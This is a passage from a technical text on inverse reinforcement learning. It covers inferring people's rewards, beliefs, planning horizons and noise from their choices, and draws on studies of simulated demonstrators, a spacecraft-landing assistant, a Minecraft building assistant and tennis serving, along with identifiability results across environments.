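| On the known-reward task | Gap the person faces | True β per token | Target gap |
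|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tokens matter | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| The better button takes effort that costs the person 1 token | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pleasing the experimenter with a correct press is worth 1 token | 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Boredom leads to random presses on 50 of the 200 trials | 2 | 0.71 when attentive | 2.1 |

Testing more known gaps can distinguish some of these. If the two buttons pay the same, the person who dislikes the effort presses the harder one only 27% of the time, while the person who cares only about tokens presses it half the time. A very large gap reveals the bored person, because anyone who presses at random on a quarter of the trials will be right at most 87.5% of the time, however much is at stake. A motive that grows with the payment is harder to detect. If pleasing the experimenter feels twice as good when twice as many tokens are at stake, it looks exactly like a higher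 β.

Experimenters can also try to remove other motives. In Smith's market experiments, each trader received 5 cents per trade to offset the bother of trading, and subjects knew only their own payoffs, which made it hard to act on envy or generosity. He also advised making rewards large relative to the complexity of the task. These precautions make the reward better known, but they make the known-reward task less like ordinary life, where effort and other people's opinions are always present. An observer who gets a clean estimate of β this way may have more trouble applying it to the target task.

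### Fitting a false belief

The bias in the likelihood L₁(b) doesn't have to be random noise. Suppose a person chooses between 4 tokens for certain and a gamble that pays 10 tokens half the time. The gamble is worth 5 tokens on average, but the person takes it only 27% of the time. If noise is the only bias in the model, the log-odds of −1 and the gap of +1 token give β = −1, and the person appears to work against their own interests.

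We can now add a parameter q for the person's believed probability of winning. The log-odds of gambling become β(10q − 4). If the button task has already given β = 0.5, then 10q − 4 = −2 and q = 0.2. The person chooses sensibly for someone who thinks the gamble pays off one time in five. The observer needed both tasks because a single percentage cannot determine both β and q. A dislike of risk could also explain the refusals, and the observer would need gambles with other odds and prizes to distinguish it from pessimism.

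The fitted belief changes the value inferred from the target choices. Suppose the person is indifferent between 4 certain tokens and another gamble, where the true chance of winning a prize of unknown value is again one half. The prize is worth 8 tokens to them if they know the odds, but 20 if they believe the chance is 0.2.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied this approach to people's beliefs about how their actions work. Their model assumes softmax choice, with the values Q computed from the dynamics the person believes in, T̂, instead of the real dynamics. For each known reward rᵢ,

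Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

where Vᵢ(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Qᵢ(s′, a′)) over the actions a′, a smoothed version of the maximum. The algorithm searches for one set of beliefs T̂ that makes the person's actions likely on all the known-reward tasks together. To infer an unknown reward, the observer then puts T̂ into the same equation in place of the real dynamics.

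The tasks must have different goals. If they all had the same goal, the belief that every action leads straight to it would explain any behaviour, so the fitted beliefs would be worthless. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play a game of landing a spacecraft at one of nine sites, and treated each site as a separate task. The belief that every button leads to site three can't explain how someone flies to site seven. According to the fitted beliefs, players thought the game ran more slowly than it did, which would explain why they often crashed into the ground. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed during play, so it suits someone who has practised and still finds the controls confusing better than a beginner who learns with every attempt. It could in principle work with unknown rewards too, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

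Researchers have used maximum likelihood to estimate other mistaken beliefs about the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovers what a simulated forager believes about where and how often food appears. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), the bias parameters govern which objects a driver pays attention to. The observer can't see which objects the driver noticed, so the likelihood sums the probability of the driver's behavior over every possible set of noticed objects.

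### Fitting a short planning horizon

A person with a planning horizon of h looks only h steps ahead. Their values follow from a recursion that starts at Q₀ = 0:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

Suppose the left path gives 3 tokens now and nothing afterwards, while the right path gives 1 token now and 6 at the next step, with no discounting. With β = 0.5, a person who looks one step ahead sees a 2-token advantage for the left and goes right 27% of the time, while a person who looks two steps ahead sees a 4-token advantage for the right and goes right 88% of the time. Two hundred trials would easily distinguish them. Even an observer who did not know β could tell them apart, because no positive β makes the one-step planner go right more than half the time.

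*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* describes an experiment of this kind. People touched disks on a scrolling screen, and at each step could touch only one of the next two disks. Bigger disks scored more, so people could see the reward of every path and didn't have to learn it. The researchers simulated ideal players with different planning depths and found which ones chose most like each person. People traded depth against how often they recalculated, and planned further ahead when the task was easier. *Approximate planning in spatial search* reports that stronger players of chess and Four in a Row search deeper. So a planning depth measured on one task may depend on that task and the person's experience with it as much as on the person.

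A model can allow for this by letting the horizon vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) treats each decision as a mixture of policies with different horizons, with weights that depend on the state. It also drops the assumption that people ignore everything beyond the horizon, and assumes they evaluate it using values learned from past outcomes. These learned values make foresight harder to measure. Someone who has often walked the right-hand path may choose it because it has turned out well before, without planning two steps ahead, and an observer using the simple recursion would credit them with foresight they lack on unfamiliar ground.

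### A task has to provoke the bias

If the right path in the example paid 7 tokens immediately and nothing later, it would still be worth 7 in total against 3 for the left, but a person who looks one step ahead would make the same choices as a person who looks ten steps ahead. The likelihood would be equal for every horizon, so the posterior would be the same as the prior however many trials the observer ran. The button task has this defect for nearly every bias in this section, because it has no later steps to overlook and no odds to misjudge. A person with a horizon of one and a badly wrong idea of probability could still have the β of 0.5 that the observer measured.

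A task can often measure a bias over only part of its range. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) studied a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. Simulated players with planning horizons of 7 and 9 behaved almost identically, and the researchers used 7 to represent every horizon from 4 to 9. This simplification is harmless for predicting play in that game, but whether a person plans seven or nine steps ahead matters a great deal in a target task with a payoff nine steps away.

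Noise can go unmeasured in the same way. If the person presses the better button 200 times out of 200, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows and has no maximum. The observer can say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%, which puts β above roughly 2.1 per token, but can't put an upper limit on β. On the target task, log-odds of 1.5 would then mean a gap of at most 0.7 tokens and possibly almost none. When a task is easy and the stakes are high, the person's goal is very clear, but they make too few mistakes for the observer to estimate β.

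## What studies with known rewards have found

When the demonstrator is a computer program, researchers can know the true reward on every task, hide some of those rewards from a method, and check how well it recovers them. Shah and colleagues tested their neural-network version of the two-stage method this way. They chose a network because people may have biases that nobody has thought to model.

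### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Their Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator plans the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. This assumption does not rule out the negated reward, so they added one of two further assumptions. Assumption 2a is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and Assumption 2b is that the observer knows the reward on some tasks. They wrote a separate algorithm for each of these two.

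Each environment was a grid of 14 by 14 squares with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and each move had some chance of slipping sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally, and five had biases:

- The myopic demonstrator looked only a short way ahead, so it went to nearby rewards and never considered distant ones.
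- The naive demonstrator overvalued immediate rewards and did not foresee this, so it could set out for a large reward and stop at a small one on the way.
- The sophisticated demonstrator had the same weakness but foresaw it, and took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
- The overconfident demonstrator thought the likeliest result of a move was even likelier than it was, and took risky shortcuts.
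- The underconfident demonstrator made the opposite mistake and took long detours around penalties.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that used softmax choice, which made twelve in all.

The network was a *value iteration network*, which takes a grid and a reward and returns a policy. Value iteration computes Q by applying its equation repeatedly, which spreads the value of a reward outwards to the squares from which the demonstrator could reach it. The network has ten rounds of a similar calculation built in, but it learns from data how value spreads.

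For each demonstrator, the researchers had 8,000 policies, each specifying what the demonstrator would do in every square of a grid. Algorithm 1, which relies on known rewards, used 7,000 of these policies to train the network to produce policies like the demonstrator's when given the true rewards. It then froze the network's weights and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000 grids. Starting from a guess at the reward, it adjusted the guess in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the network's policy and the demonstrator's.

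Algorithm 2 used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated examples and used that network to initially estimate the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusted the network's weights and its reward estimates together. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimal or a softmax planner and then kept their weights fixed, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator plans that way.

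Each method's score is the true reward earned by a plan that is optimal for the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible. The last two columns of the table average the published results for individual demonstrators.

| How the observer models the demonstrator | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Network and rewards trained jointly from an optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
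| Network that assumes softmax choice | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network and rewards trained jointly without that start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |

### Where known rewards helped

Known rewards gave the best average, but the benefit was uneven. For demonstrators without noise, a network trained on known rewards did no better than one that assumed the demonstrator was optimal. For noisy demonstrators, it beat the softmax assumption by about 8 points. Nearly all of that gain came from two of the six noisy demonstrators, the naive and sophisticated planners, where known rewards gave nearly 99%, against 77% and 75% under the softmax assumption. For the other four, both methods averaged 89%.

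For most of these demonstrators, using known rewards worked about as well as the better of two standard assumptions. That is still useful to an observer who does not know which assumption is better, because the wrong one can give very poor results. For example, assuming optimality gave just 8.5% for a demonstrator whose only defect was noise.

Algorithm 1 did not always beat Algorithm 2, even though it had more information. For the overconfident demonstrator without noise, it scored 82%, compared with 87% for joint training. Shah and colleagues think this is because Algorithm 2 starts from an optimal planner, which is close to the truth for most of the demonstrators they tested. An observer with known rewards could start from an optimal planner too, but they did not report that combination.

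The scoring also tolerates large errors in the inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well for demonstrators without noise because these demonstrators usually end up at the best square. An observer who identifies that square can earn nearly the maximum by walking there and staying, even if the other six inferred rewards are badly wrong. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards have the right relative sizes, which an assistant would need to make trade-offs for someone.

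Joint training without the optimal start scored only 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with what the demonstrators were doing. Yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 62% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although it recovered the reward almost perfectly. High accuracy is hard to achieve on this test because several actions are often equally good. Even so, the results are a warning for studies of real people, where there is no true reward to check against, because an analyst who chose the method that predicted best could choose one that had inferred the wrong rewards.

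### Whether the network cost more than it gained

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. To measure that loss, they replaced the network with an exact calculation of near-optimal behaviour. The calculation gave 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards.

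That puts the loss at about 11 points. Using known rewards gained an average of about 10 points over the softmax assumption and 22 over the optimality assumption, so "dwarfed" is too strong. The 98.1% also comes from a case where the exact planner's assumption was correct. The exact planner also did well on the biased demonstrators without noise, scoring 87.5% for the myopic one and at least 96% for the rest. But with noise, its score fell to about 48% for the naive and sophisticated demonstrators and 8.7% for two others. For the six noisy demonstrators, the network trained on known rewards scored 92%, against 48% for the exact planner. That comparison is more relevant because real people are noisy.

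The comparison did not include an exact planner with a few adjustable parameters, such as β and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, fitted on the 7,000 known tasks. Such a planner would avoid the network's approximation error without assuming near-optimality. It could still miss biases that nobody had thought of, which the network was meant to capture. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on biases that psychologists have already described.

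Some of the network's error may come from its small size, since ten rounds can carry value only a limited distance around the walls of a 14 by 14 grid. The researchers expected better networks to make the approach more practical. The amount of data needed is a harder problem, because nobody could write down what they would do in every square of 7,000 mazes.

### Helping people whose goal is hidden

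Studies with people have much less data. Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by using at most seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, to describe each player's beliefs about a spacecraft game. They then used the fitted beliefs to help the 12 players land, without telling the program which site a player was aiming for. When a player pressed a button, the program calculated where the player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters that would bring it closest to that point under the real physics.

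Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their *intended* actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that their actions were carried out rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance. This is what one would expect if the program was replacing their button presses with what they meant to do.

The improvement does not prove that the fitted beliefs were the players' real beliefs. With help, the craft flew 30% slower on average, and a program that only slowed it down might also have helped. People with slow reactions might also play as though they believed the game was slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might instead know the physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The explanation may not matter for landing this spacecraft, but it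 would matter on another task, because slow reactions would affect any fast game, while a mistaken belief about this spacecraft might affect nothing else.

Reward inference was tested only in simulation, with a demonstrator on a grid that had false beliefs about what its moves did. A standard method that assumed the demonstrator knew the real dynamics learned the wrong rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when it used beliefs fitted on known-reward tasks. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first.

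Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea to a much larger problem. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. To learn how people build, they recorded five people in 18 sessions. The researchers knew the goal because they assigned each player a house to build, shown as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. Each correct change to a block earned 1 point and each wrong change lost 1.

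From these sessions they built models that predict a player's next action from the blueprint and the current state of the building. They compared these with models that learned to maximise the score and used no human data, one of which approximated softmax choice. The table shows how much of a house each kind of model built alone in ten minutes, and the typical probability it gave to the action a person really took. (The probabilities assume that the published scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.)

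| Model of the player | House built in 10 minutes | Probability given to the person's action |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the score, approximating softmax choice | 99% | less than 0.001% |
| Maximises the score by searching ahead | 100% | 0.1% |
| Imitates the recorded players | 41% | 15% |
| Searches ahead, guided by the imitation model | 75% | 14% |
| Real players | 80% | |

The models that only maximised the score built too fast and predicted people very badly. The imitation model predicted people well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. A model combining the two approaches was nearly as accurate as the imitation model and built at a realistic pace. These results count against the usual assumption of noisy optimality, but the test was slightly unfair because the researchers did not adjust the noise to match the recorded players, as someone fitting β would have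 done.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant by having it build many different houses with the combined model. On new houses, the assistant built 26% of the structure and cut the simulated player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper built only 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. With the new assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had made the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

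Eighteen sessions with known goals were enough to train an assistant that helped people with goals it had never seen. Some of that help required little insight into the player, since almost any house needs a foundation and the assistant had practised on a large collection of houses. The results are good evidence that a model of behaviour can carry over from one assigned goal to another in the same game. But the players in the final study were copying a blueprint, so the results don't cover people building whatever they like, who might experiment or change their minds halfway through.

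### Taking winning as the reward

Professional tennis players already try to win, with large prizes at stake, so no experimenter has to assign them a goal. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) took winning as the reward and estimated what servers believe from thousands of serves recorded by volunteers in the Match Charting Project, an online database.

A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body. Good players mix the three, because a receiver can prepare for a predictable serve. But a server who cares only about winning will keep mixing only if all three directions seem about equally good. If one seemed better, the server would use it more, until the receiver adjusted and the advantage disappeared.

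Anderson and colleagues estimated how often each kind of serve landed in and led to a won point, allowing for the score and the direction of recent serves. For nine of the ten pairs of elite players they studied most closely, they rejected the hypothesis that the three directions were equally likely to win the point. They then fitted a model in which servers choose the best direction according to their own beliefs, with a small random element. The model fit best when servers underestimated how much the directions differed. The researchers concluded that the servers' main problem was mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than an inability to act on those beliefs.

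Even with the reward known, the estimates of those beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to look. Andre Agassi won 87% of his service games (runs of points with one player serving) against Pete Sampras. A model in which he plans the whole game gives beliefs that imply he would win 72%, while one in which he thinks only about the current point gives beliefs that imply 85%. His beliefs look very pessimistic under the first model and nearly right on average under the second.

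The researchers chose between horizons by comparing how well each one fitted. Planning for the current point fitted best for four of the ten pairs, planning for a single serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. For the other two, a purely descriptive model fitted better than any of them.

If servers' beliefs are wrong, correcting them should win more games. Anderson and colleagues calculated that choosing the best serve directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. This may overstate the gain, because the calculation picks whichever direction looks best in each situation, and with 1,405 recorded serves some directions will look best by luck.

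The researchers checked for this by simulating 500 sets of winning chances around their estimates, and the new strategy still did better. But the simulations are centred on the same estimates that the strategy exploits, so they retain any errors that happen to favour it. Testing the strategy on matches left out of the estimation would be a stronger check.

A reviewer of the paper objected that players know things the records omit, such as how tired they are, so an observer without that knowledge could mistake a well-informed choice for an error. Anderson and colleagues replied that their strategies use less information than the players have and still win more on average.

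### When winning is not the whole reward

All of these estimates assume that a player values nothing but winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used records from the same project and made nearly the opposite assumption. In this model players never make mistakes in choosing how much risk to take on a serve, but they may care how they win. A point won by the serve alone is worth 1, and a point won in a longer rally is worth 1 + δ. The server maximises

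P(win the point) + δ × P(win the point in a rally)

A positive δ means that the player would give up some chance of winning for the sake of winning in a rally. Dupuy estimated a positive δ for 119 of 151 players, and it was statistically significant for 76 of them. It was significantly negative for only three. Without this preference, players would serve more aggressively, and the share of points they win on their serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. This would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

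Caution can come from a player's values or from a bias. Suppose a safe second serve wins 50 of every 100 points, 40 of them in rallies, while a bold one wins 52, 30 of them in rallies. A player who cares only about winning should choose the bold serve. A player who places an extra value δ on each point won in a rally should choose the safe one if δ is above 0.2, because 0.50 + 0.40δ is then greater than 0.52 + 0.30δ. But a player who only wants to win would also choose the safe serve if they overestimated how often the bold one goes out. A coach should encourage the mistaken player to serve harder, but has no such reason to correct the one who enjoys rallies.

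Dupuy supports the first explanation with interviews in which players talk about enjoyment. Dupuy also notes that top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies, even though servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. The practice figure is weak evidence, since players may practise rallies because rallies are complicated. Dupuy's model extends an earlier one by Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus, who treated departures from the best serving strategy as inefficiency.

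Anderson and colleagues studied the direction of serves and Dupuy studied their riskiness, so both could be right. But each gets a clear answer by assuming the other kind of explanation is false. One assumes that players make no mistakes, so any shortfall must be a preference, and the other assumes that they want only to win, so any shortfall must be a mistake. Higher stakes might help to separate the two explanations, because a taste for rallies should matter less when a point is worth more, while a mistaken belief about the serve should not change.

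Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* that asking players for their aim does not settle the question either. Eight university players each chose the four spots on the court they thought best to aim at, and an assistant taped an X on each spot. The players hit a total of 567 serves at these targets.

The researchers looked at first and second serves separately for each player and target, which gave 64 combinations. In 56 of them, the serves centred further inside the court than the X, away from the sideline or centre line the player was aiming near. Among those combinations, the average shift was 37 centimetres on first serves and 56 centimetres on second serves, even though every player had said they would aim at the same spots on both serves.

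Sandholtz and colleagues also calculated where each player should have aimed to win the most points. They combined the scatter of that player's serves with a model, based on professional matches, of how often a serve landing in each spot wins the point. The best spot was further inside than the X in 61 of the 64 combinations. The players' actual serves were much closer to the best spot than the X was, and differed from it by more than estimation error could explain in only 17 combinations. Some of those 17 may not be real mistakes, because the win rates come from professionals.

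The players had a consistent bias of about half a metre if their reward was hitting the X. If it was winning the point, most of that bias disappears, and the mistake was in what they said they were aiming for. The researchers had asked for both, telling players to aim at the X and to serve as they would in a match. The players may have chosen ambitious targets to impress the assistant coach who was watching, or they may have known how to serve well without being able to describe it. Either way, an observer who treated the X as the known reward could correct for an error the players were not making.

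## Observing the same reward under different dynamics

Someone who often walks to the park may enjoy the walk or enjoy being there. An observer could not learn which from more days of the same behaviour, but might from days when a flooded path sometimes forces the person to turn back. This approach needs no task with a known reward. The observer changes the dynamics while the person and their unknown reward stay the same, then looks for a reward that explains what the person does in both environments.

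### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose there are two states, home and park, and at each step the person either stays or moves. Moving always takes them to the other place, and γ is 0.9. At home they move 73% of the time, and in the park they stay 73% of the time.

To work out which rewards would explain this, let V(s) be the total value the person expects from state s onwards. The theorems in this section use the same smoothed maximum as Reddy and colleagues, here with β written out:

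V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Softmax choice then gives each action the probability

π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives an equation for the reward:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, β and γ knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V could be any function that assigns a number to each state. Replacing V in the equation with any such function v defines a reward. Under this reward, an action's immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state equals (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of this over the actions is v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1, so v satisfies the equation that defines the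 value function. When γ is below 1, only one function satisfies that equation, so v is the value function for this reward, and the person's softmax policy is the one the observer saw.

A single environment therefore leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state, which is how many more free parameters a reward function has than a policy. One of them only adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless. The others leave present reward mixed up with expected future reward.

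The table gives three rewards that explain the visits to the park equally well, assuming β = 1 and a reward of 0 for staying at home.

| What the person values | Stay at home | Leave home | Stay in the park | Leave the park | Value of starting in the park instead of at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out from home, and settling down in the park | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Being in the park | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
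| The walk there, though the walk back is awful | 0 | 19 | −1 | −20 | −20 |

Suppose an assistant could effortlessly put the person in the park. That would help someone who likes being there, make no difference to someone who enjoys setting out, and take the walk away from someone who loves it. The assistant needs the information in the last column, but the observer can choose those entries freely.

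### Reward shaping

These rewards differ by a transformation that programmers have long used, called *reward shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding certain bonuses to a reward doesn't change which policy is best. A programmer might use such bonuses to give a learning robot credit for progress towards a distant goal.

The bonuses have to cancel out over time. To get from "enjoys setting out" to "likes being in the park", we subtract 1 from the reward for leaving home and add 1.11 to the reward for leaving the park. The person leaves the park at least one step after setting out. If they leave on the very next step, the added 1.11 is worth 1 at the time they set out, because γ = 0.9. If they stay longer, we add 0.11 for each extra step, which makes up for the delay. The changes don't make any plan better or worse relative to another, so behaviour stays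 the same.

Shaping in its original form is harmless in every environment because the penalty depends on where the person actually ends up. A reward on states and actions instead penalizes setting out, by an amount calculated from the old dynamics. If half of all attempts to leave home now fail, the person still gets the full penalty for each attempt but reaches the park, and gets the offsetting bonus, only half as often. The penalties and bonuses no longer cancel, so people who behaved identically in the old environment behave differently in the new one.

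Cao and colleagues point out that one common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids the ambiguity by implicitly assuming that the value function is constant. In the example, the method would infer that the person enjoys setting out, whether or not that was true.

### Subtracting one environment from another

With two environments, the observer has two equations for the same reward. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

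[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] = (1/β) [log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s)]

The right-hand side comes from the observed policies. The left-hand side is linear in the unknown values v₁ and v₂, so the equations form a linear system with one equation for each state-action pair and 2|S| unknowns. Once the observer has v₁, the earlier equation gives the reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the two environments are different enough, but they state the condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. They put the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ in a matrix with 2|S| columns and compute its *rank*, the size of the largest set of columns in which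 none is a linear combination of the others. The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ₁) to every v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every v₂ without changing behaviour. The reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. If the rank is lower, some other change to the reward also leaves both policies unchanged. With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

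In the park example, let the second environment be the same as the first except that a move fails with probability ε and leaves the person where they were. The matrix is:

| Choice | v₁(home) | v₁(park) | v₂(home) | v₂(park) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in the park | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Leave home | 1 | −0.9 | −(1 − 0.9ε) | 0.9(1 − ε) |
| Leave the park | −0.9 | 1 | 0.9(1 − ε) | −(1 − 0.9ε) |

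We can find the rank by adding the v₁(home) column to the v₂(home) column, and the v₁(park) column to the v₂(park) column. The sums are (0, 0, 0.9ε, −0.9ε) and (0, 0, −0.9ε, 0.9ε), which are negatives of each other. At ε = 0.5 they add one independent column, so the rank is 2 + 1 = 3. That equals 2|S| − 1, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant. At ε = 0 both sums are zero and the rank is only 2, because the environments are identical and the second adds no information about the reward.

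At ε = 0.5, the person who enjoys setting out still leaves home 73% of the time. The person who likes being in the park leaves 71% of the time and the one who loves the walk 93%, so unlimited data would distinguish all three.

The equations can also have no solution. In that case no single reward explains both policies, so at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

### How different the environments need to be

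Any ε above 0 gives rank 3, even one in a million. But an observer with limited data needs the person's behaviour to change noticeably, and 71% is close to 73%.

Let Δ be the value of starting in the park instead of at home in the first environment, as in the last column of the table of rewards. Solving the equations for this example gives the log-odds of choosing the park (leaving home, or staying in the park) in the second environment:

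log-odds = 1 − 0.09εΔ / (1 − 0.9ε)

To estimate Δ, the observer has to invert this relation by multiplying by (1 − 0.9ε)/(0.09ε), which also multiplies any sampling error. For small ε this factor is about 11/ε, so the error grows as 1/ε. The next table assumes that the observer knows the first policy exactly, sees 200 choices in the second environment, and is watching the person who likes being in the park, whose true Δ is 1.11.

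| Chance that a move fails (ε) | How often the person chooses the park | Error multiplied by | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 71.3% | 12 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 72.9% | 101 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 1,101 | 176 |

Even at ε = 0.5, where the theorem guarantees identification, 200 choices give almost no information about Δ. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 8,000. The response is so weak because two effects nearly cancel. Failed moves make setting out less worthwhile, but they also make both places harder to leave, which raises the advantage of being in the park from 1.11 to 2.02.

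The best second environment in the table is one where moving never works. Staying and moving then lead to the same place, so the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. Someone who likes being in the park becomes indifferent, while someone who enjoys setting out still tries to leave home 73% of the time.

The observer may also have to estimate the dynamics from data, and the rank is very sensitive to small errors. Two identical environments will look slightly different in any finite sample, so a naive calculation would report that the reward was identifiable. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix (a measure of how far the matrix is from losing another unit of rank), and let e be the largest error in any estimated transition matrix. The true matrix has the required rank if

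σ > e √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

In the park example at ε = 0.5, σ is about 0.042. The observer would need to know the failure probability to within about one percentage point to pass this test. The test is conservative, so failing it would not show that the reward was unidentifiable.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition can be badly misleading when data are limited. In its example, a demonstrator gets a reward in one of two states. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the demonstrator goes next, so any reward that depends only on the state explains the behaviour, including the true reward with its sign flipped. In the second environment, one action in one state very slightly affects where the demonstrator goes next. The rank condition now holds,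 yet the flipped reward still fits the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. An assistant that relied on the flipped reward would do badly in a third environment where the demonstrator could choose to stay in the rewarding state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle θ between the changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged in one environment and those that do so in the other, instead of the rank. If the angle is wide, a reward that nearly fits in both environments must be close to the true one, up to a constant. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). In the park example, θ is only 2.7 degrees when half of all moves fail, but 42 degrees when all of them do. The bound also contains a constant that, for softmax choice, grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee is loose for anyone who plans far ahead. They acknowledge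 that the constants tend to be large and leave open how far these can be improved.

A test of the idea used simulated demonstrators on a grid, one pushed by a north wind and the other by an east wind. As the winds got stronger, the angle between the environments widened and the inferred reward came closer to the true one. The inferred reward also led to better plans under a south wind, which neither demonstrator had faced.

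### Patience, deadlines and simpler rewards

The dynamics can stay the same if the discount factor changes. Someone who cares little about the future chooses mostly by immediate reward, so comparing them with a more patient person who wants the same things helps to separate present from future reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that two discount factors in one environment identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. The original park environment meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different places.

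A single person is unlikely to have two discount factors, so in practice this means observing two people and assuming that they share a reward. The observer must also know how patient each of them is. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied what happens when the observer does not know this. With the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains the behaviour or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may be false. The second outcome is worse, because an observer who finds a unique answer has little reason to doubt it. In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the behaviour itself helped to show how patient each demonstrator was. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that adding less competent demonstrators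 to an optimal one can also greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit.

A deadline can also make it possible to identify the reward from one person in one environment. Suppose the person in the park example knows that they have two steps left and that nothing afterwards matters. On the last step, their choice reveals only the difference between the immediate rewards of staying and moving. One step earlier, their choice also depends on where they want to spend the last step. Together, these choices identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions, extending a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and colleagues. The reward must not change as the deadline approaches, which would be doubtful for the student with a paper due.

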